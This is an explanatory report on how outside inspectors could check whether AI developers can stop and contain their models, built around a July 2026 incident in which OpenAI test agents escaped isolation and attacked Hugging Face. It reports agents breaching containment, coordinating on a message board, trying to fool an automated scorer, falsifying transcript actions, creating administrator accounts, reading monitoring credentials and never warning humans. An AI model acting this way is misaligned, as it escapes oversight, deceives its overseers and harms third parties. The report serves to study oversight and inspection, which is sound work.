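# Independent inspection of AI developers' ability to stop and contain their models

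## What is to be checked: stopping and containing an AI system

In an independent inspection of an AI developer, an outside body examines the company's systems, staff and procedures and reports whether they work as the company claims. Part of the inspection concerns emergencies and checks whether the developer can stop a model that is doing harm and keep a running model within set limits. These checks matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nuclear plants, airlines and banks have been inspected for decades, but inspection of AI developers is new and its vocabulary is unsettled.

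The matter became pressing in July 2026. During an internal security test, as Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts, software agents run by OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months later the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA set out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", run drills, and work with independent auditors. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

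### What there is to stop

A frontier model in use consists of several things in several places, and they do not all stop in the same way, though people talk about switching off a model as if it were one machine.

An AI system is built on its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a very large file. The file does nothing on its own, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that wants to be sure a model has stopped must therefore also know where the copies of the file are.

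To serve users, the developer loads the weights onto many servers, and each loaded set is a running copy. Ending these copies is ordinary data-centre work. The developer refuses new requests, shuts down the processes, and turns off the software that automatically replaces failed copies, because it would otherwise replace the ones just ended. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper on how authorities could restrict AI work, rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while the systems stay inside data centres. The difficulty is mostly commercial, since every customer product that depends on the model fails at once.

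A training run is a long computing job in which thousands of chips adjust a model's weights and save a snapshot, or checkpoint, at intervals. An operator can stop the job quickly and lose only the work since the last checkpoint. But the checkpoints remain, and each can be run as a model. If the model misbehaved during training, the misbehaviour may have been trained into the recent checkpoints. The October practices therefore call for recovery procedures that do not reinforce the pattern behind the incident or make later problems harder to detect, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

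Agents are harder to stop than models alone. An agent is a model joined to a harness, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools, and Homeland Security News Wire points out that an instruction to stop does little if the tools still work. The agent also holds credentials. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, listed them: execution roles, API keys (passwords that programs use), service accounts, trust links between services, and tokens that pass authority from one program to another. Any of these may remain usable after the process that used them ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the same workshop warned that isolating one host machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services.

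Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed to another system. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which may still be carried out after the agent that sent it has been shut down. Somebody then has to find out whether the money is pending, gone or recoverable.

Finally, cloud companies run copies of other firms' models on their own machines and sell access to them. The developer cannot shut down those machines itself, so it needs either a technical means of disabling the copies or a contract that obliges the cloud company to disable them and a contact there who can be reached at night.

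### Termination and containment

Termination capability is a developer's proven ability to stop a model's running copies, training runs and agents, and to confirm that they have stopped. Containment capability is its proven ability to keep a running model within set limits on network access, data, credentials and actions. Both definitions require proof because a diagram of a shutdown system does not show that the system works.

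A developer can have the ability to stop an AI system without the ability to contain it, and vice versa. Suppose an agent in a test is meant to reach only ten internal machines, but it reaches a public website through a badly configured gateway and uploads a file. Staff notice, kill every copy of the agent within five minutes and check that none is left. They have stopped the agent, but containment failed and the file is still on the website.

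Suppose 200 agents are running in a sealed test network, with credentials that give no access to anything outside it. Staff send the stop command, but 15 agents keep running because a scheduling program restarts them. Termination has failed but containment has held, so the failure only wastes some computing time and inconveniences the engineers.

A containment failure can be more serious than a termination failure, because if a copy of the weights leaves the company, the developer loses the power to terminate that copy, probably for good. If termination fails but containment holds, the developer has time to try again. The October practices reflect this difference. NIST, NSA and CISA call for particular attention to channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored, and they recommend restricting network access to a strict list of permitted destinations.

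The time gained this way is limited. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "containment" on a larger scale, for the steps authorities take to stop a catastrophic incident by cutting off computing, networks or power, but his reasoning also applies to a single company. Operators need not destroy a contained system at once, but if they relax the containment before removing the threat, they face the same threat again.

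### A switch, somebody to press it, and the will to press it

A developer's stop command protects people only if it works and someone on duty is both authorized and willing to give it.

Engineers can directly test the mechanism that stops or contains a model, and the test has to cover the mechanism itself, not just the model's instructions. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* distinguishes a policy that an agent is expected to follow from a control that prevents it from acting. Written instructions to stay within a task are a policy, even if the model usually obeys them.

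Inspectors would check who has authority to stop a model by examining documents and duty rosters. The October practices, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, would have training runs and evaluations start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Authority to stop a run is a separate question, and an inspector would want to know whether an engineer on shift at night or on a weekend can act alone or must first reach an executive. Authority is even less clear when a model is built into another company's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the switch belongs to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer.

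Willingness is the hardest to verify, because developers have reasons not to shut a model down. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with deployed models, notes that a full shutdown can break applications and drive customers to competitors, and that in some industries the interruption itself could lead to deaths. It also raises the concern that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it. Executives will also hesitate longer if they can't tell which agents are affected and have to stop everything. The incident-response framework of Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation unable to grasp the scope of an incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

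An inspector can judge that executive's willingness to stop a model only indirectly, by checking how long past alarms waited for a decision and whether the company has committed in writing to stop at a stated threshold. The inspector can also watch a containment drill, a planned exercise in which staff and systems must detect, stop or isolate a model under realistic conditions. Even a good drill is imperfect evidence of willingness, because the company doesn't lose customers during a drill.

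### Stop time

These questions can be combined into one measurable quantity, stop time, which is the time from the first harmful action to confirmed stop. It has four parts: detection, decision, execution and confirmation. A hypothetical case shows how they compare. In this case, 1,200 agents (roughly the number that the nonprofit METR counted in the July incident) each take 10 actions a minute. Together they take 12,000 actions a minute, or 360,000 in 30 minutes. When the stop command comes, it misses 60 agents.

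| Part of stop time | Minutes | Agents still running | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Decision | 16 | 1,200 | 192,000 |
| Execution | 4 | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| Confirmation | 10 | 60 | 6,000 |

Replacing the four-minute switch with an instantaneous one would prevent 48,000 actions. Halving the decision time would prevent 96,000 without any change to the switch. If nobody carried out the confirmation, the 60 missed agents would take 864,000 actions over the following day, more than twice as many as the whole fleet took before the stop. The model is crude, because most of those actions might be harmless file reads and one early action might do all the damage. But it shows why an inspector would learn rather little from a demonstration of the switch alone.

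Ten minutes for detection is also generous. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compares a kill switch to a brake, which the driver still has to know when to press. Reported delays are much longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The same column cites 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach and about four months before Google confirmed one, though notifying and confirming are not the same as noticing. The columnist is also an executive at Mitiga, so he has an interest in the subject. Still, Verma (2026), writing from a research institute, similarly judges in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that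 detection of loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

There is a limit to how quickly a human can decide to intervene. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react, according to MeriTalk. The usual answer is automation. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions set up beforehand, for accidental failures, and graduated, deliberately authorised measures when a system is working against the response. OpenAI has acknowledged a need for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures", according to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*. The October practices call for automatic shutdown of the affected runs, a pause for similar agents, and a shutdown policy that also covers cases where monitoring fails or someone tampers with it.

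With an automatic system, however, a person still makes the decision in advance, when setting the trigger. An inspector would need to see that trigger, the record of false alarms, and the list of people who can turn off the automatic system.

Carrying out a stop involves more than ending a process. A product from the security company CrowdStrike, described by Cybernews, ends an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts its network access. According to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported by Gulf News, operators may also need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

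To confirm that a stop command worked, Tsipursky proposes a simple trial in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending notice to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky rightly does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, because the dashboard can only cover the agents it tracks. The problem of completeness is whether the list of running copies that the stop command reaches includes every running copy.

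### RAND's findings on preparedness

A year before the Hugging Face incident, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined how prepared governments and developers were for a more serious event, the loss of control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The researchers found gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

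Somani and colleagues found no consensus about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with those capabilities, or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent parties. AI companies' published safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation, and there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls, malware detection and similar tools are essential for containment but may not suffice, and containment measures may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend defined escalation protocols with regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment measures.

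The escalation finding bears most directly on stop time, because without an agreed threshold, staff have to argue during an incident about whether it is one. This is partly because definitions of loss of control set very different bars, even as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes growing attention to the subject among policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans being unable to reliably direct or shut down AI systems, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A swarm of agents that staff could stop within the hour would meet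 neither definition.

The October practices set a lower and more useful threshold. They define a "control incident" as any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, and they also count near-misses, which gives staff grounds to act early. But NIST, NSA and CISA leave each organisation to set its own indicators and criteria, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. RAND's escalation gap has narrowed since 2025 but has not closed.

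### Copies that no developer can stop

Some copies of a model are beyond the developer's termination capability. If a thief takes the weights and runs them on other machines, the developer has no way to send those copies a command. If the developer publishes the weights, as some companies do, anyone can download, alter and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. Somani and colleagues add that such models are hard even to monitor, since people can use and modify them with little oversight. Authorities might trace a stray copy and shut down the machines it runs on, but that would not be a capability of the developer.

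An inspector therefore has to state the scope of any finding about termination, for instance "all copies on machines that the developer or its contracted partners control". If the model's weights are closed, the inspection should also cover the security of the weight file, because every other result depends on it. If the weights are open, an inspector could still test whether the developer can stop its own service and its own agents. A passing result would be accurate but would give no assurance about copies elsewhere.

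### A developer's capability and a model's behaviour

An independent verification organisation (IVO), a body recognised as competent to assess AI systems and developers, may carry out the inspection. In California, the state designates such bodies under a law known as SB 813. An IVO might send staff to visit the developer's site or station an embedded inspector there. Either way, inspectors would need managed access, which means rules that let them check a fact on site while keeping unrelated secrets hidden.

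The inspectors' task differs from that of most outside testers of AI, who now evaluate how a model behaves. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 related actions and no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The result helps show what those models tend to do under few restrictions, but the test did not examine whether their developers could have stopped 1,200 copies, or how long that would have taken.

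Inspectors cannot tell from a model's good or bad behaviour whether the company can stop it. An evaluation of behaviour goes out of date when the model changes, while a finding about the company's ability to stop the model can go out of date when the company moves to a new cloud provider or when the only engineer who understood the shutdown script resigns.

How strong a model's containment must be depends on what the model can do. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The fact that a network contained last year's model is therefore weak evidence that it will contain the next one, and an inspector would need the new model's evaluation results before deciding how hard to test its containment.

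## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and its outside investigators

OpenAI has published enough timestamps from the July incident for anyone to calculate how long a real stop took. The incident is also the closest outsiders have come to checking a developer's containment. OpenAI let three independent researchers study the agents' records on its premises, but their terms of reference did not include containment.

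### From the first breach to the last copy

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Nearly all the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they reached each other and the internet through a shared software service and previously unknown flaws in it. The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

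| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time since breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | about 2 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | about 5 days |
| A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
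| OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | about 9 days |
| Staff report the research model's whole family shut down | 23 July | about 12 days |
| OpenAI finds one more checkpoint of that family and shuts it down | 29 July | about 18 days |

The breach went undetected for 199 of the 205 hours before the first stop. Within 13 hours of first running code on one Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, so a developer that noticed after a day would have been too late to prevent most of the damage.

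Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, without having any of OpenAI's logs. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its 21 July disclosure that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two security teams were in touch. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. The alert two days later concerned something else the agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody at OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face.

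In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs. Responders removed 22 such accounts in all.

Confirming that everything had been stopped took longer than any other step after the alert. Staff reported the model family shut down by 23 July, and OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another checkpoint still in use, with little traffic. Nothing suggests that this checkpoint did any harm, but OpenAI went ten days after the first stop without a full list of what it had to stop.

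### Warnings before the alert

The alert that OpenAI acted on came after a delay of eight days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that employees had seen signs of trouble well before that. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and linked the run to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

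The agents then overloaded the shared service, which failed on 4 July. Responders took it offline and rebuilt it after finding that someone had taken administrator control of it. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen one in May. OpenAI resumed the tests with the repaired containment on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

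The length of the detection delay depends on the starting point. It was a little over eight days from the breach of Hugging Face and about eleven and a half from the agents' return to the internet. But if the scanning alert in June counts as detection, the 22 days that followed resulted from the decision to tolerate it. The distinction matters to an inspector because slow detection and mistaken decisions need different remedies. Better monitoring would not have helped in June, when the on-call staff saw the alert and judged it tolerable.

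OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, though the page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve how well its monitors caught this kind of behaviour in its review. If the deployed system benefited from that tuning, its success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

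### What OpenAI gave the investigators

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, for a total of at most 18 person-days on site.

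OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask OpenAI for data rather than pull it from the company's systems themselves.

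METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which the investigators estimated was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process per minute, and by the last visit it had increased tenfold.

The investigators' own test showed that the first set of transcripts was far from complete. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, but found transcripts for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a plain text search, some of which the investigators already had. In a fresh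 sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and they believe they found the agents behind six more.

Any inspector could use this method. It needs two sets of records that the agents produced separately, so that each can be checked against the other, and it doesn't rely on the developer's assurance that the file is complete. It produced a useful result only on the third visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

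The conditions on publication favoured OpenAI. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It let them quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning verbatim and required them to paraphrase the rest. It also commented on successive drafts over three weeks. One useful safeguard was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without this being noted in the text. According to the statement in the final version, it had not.

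Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their substantive claims. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. The investigators answer that OpenAI was forthcoming, kept supplying data it had no duty to supply, and set a good precedent. Both points seem fair. An investigation by invitation can only be as thorough as the developer allows, and developers will be least willing to cooperate in the cases where outsiders are most needed.

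### What the investigators established

The agreement listed seven questions, all about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself encouraged the misconduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The period under study ended on 13 July, six days before the alert, so both the subject and the dates of the investigation excluded the detection and the shutdown. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its security findings, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

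Within those limits, the investigators found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The attacking agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

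A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none did so. Agents also falsified actions in at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7%, apparently as small experiments. The investigators saw no sign of large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out deletions from the message board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator control of the machines that stored it.

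At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. A study of termination would most need to explain this event, because it did more to wind down the attack than anything OpenAI is known to have done deliberately.

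In July, METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to ask which training runs had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

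### Reading the records with a relative of the attackers

Three people could not have read all the evidence. Many of the transcripts run to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts held only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

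The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Some of the problems that followed were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check.

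More worryingly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the agent analysing the transcript did not explicitly call this deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

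Neither analysis agent had plainly lied, but the investigators could not rule out lying in general. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading those agents' transcripts might have prompted it to do so again. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation". The same article quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge on "unproven and currently flawed tools" making up for "completely inadequate human time".

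This matters more for some findings than for others. The figure of about 1,200 agents matches the number of transcripts containing a particular string of text, and a person with a search tool could reproduce it. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least reliable of the three, because the model had to recognise deception by related models. The investigators' early searches for deception had missed the falsified actions entirely.

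A model from another company would have been unrelated to OpenAI's models, but it could have made its own mistakes, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its most sensitive records. As another check, the investigators read selected passages themselves, but the analysis agents had chosen most of them.

### Slower detection at Anthropic and in Australia

OpenAI's eight days seem short compared with two other cases from 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its test records and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and told the victims on 27 July. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world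 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The first breach had therefore gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. Once Anthropic looked, it needed about a day to find it. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, and bad news from a competitor prompted the search. Two of the three victims had not noticed either, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

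The Australian case, which concerned the public health insurance scheme Medicare, involves a second kind of delay, between discovering an event and reporting it. The event took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the government on 10 September. TechRadar's column gives a figure of 84 days, which, counted back from 10 September, puts the event on 18 June. On those dates, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. The reporting delay is a matter of procedure rather than monitoring, and an inspector could check it from correspondence alone.

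These delays cover only breaches that someone eventually found, so the true average is probably longer.

### The pauses as evidence

Both developers paused some work after the incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also halted some training for a time, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

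The pauses are evidence that both companies are willing to interrupt their work. OpenAI says its safety work and the associated delays significantly set back its frontier research, and Anthropic suspended its tests the same day it saw a possible problem. But OpenAI paused training when the whole industry was watching. In June, when no outsiders were watching, an on-call team faced a suspicious run and the run continued.

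The pauses show much less about the ability to stop. A company that pauses training chooses the moment, knows which jobs it wants to end and can let them save their work first. If a run has not started, the company only has to give an instruction not to begin it. In either case, nobody has to find copies that are missing from the list or revoke credentials that an agent has collected. Neither company has published how long its pause took to carry out, and no outside body timed either one.

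OpenAI's own chronology from 19 to 29 July is better evidence of its ability to stop and contain its models, and it reflects poorly on the company. The changes listed in OpenAI's technical report also include company-wide tools that let responders identify test runs by type and halt them "quickly and conclusively". OpenAI was still developing those tools in late August, which suggests that the responders in July did not have them.

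OpenAI has set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, the order to pause would come within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert. An inspector could test the rule by staging a severe alert at three in the morning and timing the response, but no outside body has published such a test.

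## Laws and bills on verification bodies and emergency shutdown

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a model, build in shutdown capabilities and assess the model's risks. Outside auditors would have checked their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year.

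The shutdown duty applied to training runs, the finished model and altered versions of it, but only where the developer controlled them. From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an auditor each year to check their compliance, according to the California Legislature's summary. They would have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the state's attorney general on request. The auditor would therefore have had to assess the shutdown capability. But the bill set no time limit for a shutdown and described no test of one, so an auditor could have passed a company based on a written plan alone.

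In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that does not require a shutdown switch. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check the developers' claims.

### California's verification bodies

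On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations. The bill had stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that seven senators opposed it in January 2026 and none did on 30 August, when the Assembly also passed it by 67 votes to 6. The July attack probably helped the bill, though legislators also amended it several times between the two Senate votes.

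AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same month, covers a wider group of inspectors. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In rough terms, a registered auditor assesses whether an AI system complies with California law, while an IVO reviews a system for safety risks in general and recommends ways to reduce them. An IVO needs enough technical expertise to do this review.

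An earlier version of SB 813 spelled out this difference. It would have created a state commission to write one set of standards for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that go well beyond it. An analysis for the California Assembly described IVOs as "super-auditors" able to assess the second set. The state's Government Operations Agency is now responsible for writing the criteria for IVOs.

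Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or an IVO. In his order of 18 September, Newsom asked officials whether the state should start requiring it. The laws will make it easier for a willing developer to find a competent inspector, and harder for an unqualified firm to pass itself off as one. Inspection will still depend on the developer's cooperation, as it did in the July investigation, when METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI chose to show them.

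### The September order

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* set deadlines for the new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its application procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. The governor's office describes this as fast-tracking, but an organisation that wants to become an IVO may not learn the criteria until more than nine months after the July attack.

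The order also told the agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- Large frontier developers would have designated IVOs on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
- IVOs would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would verify its efficacy on an ongoing basis.
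- The incidents that developers must report would include a range of loss-of-control incidents, among them the recent ones.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the governor was reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The order was stronger than the bill in one respect, since it envisaged continuing verification rather than an annual audit. But it only asked for recommendations, and it neither put inspectors in laboratories nor defined efficacy. One IVO might consider a switch effective if it ends 99% of running copies in ten minutes, while another might consider the same switch a failure, particularly if the remaining 1% hold credentials.

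### The November report

The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report dated 16 November, which Newsom presented two days later. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and that independent bodies test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.

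IVOs would need a state licence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and have sufficient access to the models. They would also give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would be a large change from the July investigation, in which OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish. A regulator who reads the full findings can also judge whether the public version leaves out anything important.

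On shutdown, the agency recommends that developers prepare risk-containment protocols and have them verified. According to the most detailed account, Al Bayan's Arabic-language *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would draw up the protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems. Independent technical bodies would test them periodically to make sure advanced models cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers.

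Including the cloud providers makes sense because some copies run on their machines. The stated purpose of the tests is too narrow, however. A stop can fail because the model resists, but in July a late alert, an earlier decision to let a suspicious run continue and a checkpoint missing from the list also delayed responders. A company could have all three problems and still pass a test of whether its model resists shutdown.

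The agency also wants the state to be able to order a shutdown itself. The developer would remain responsible for containing a fault as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not deal with a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and revise its safety guidance.

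An order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. If a court had to approve the order first, agents could keep acting during the hearing. But if an order were mistaken, the developer and its customers would lose service until a judge or the state lifted it.

Officials can give such an order only after they hear of the danger. The agency would cut the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. This would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. A report due within 48 hours could have arrived as late as 22 July, nine days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. An emergency power lets officials step in when a developer refuses to act, but it does not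 speed up detection.

The agency acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Its recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts.

### Draft bills in Sacramento

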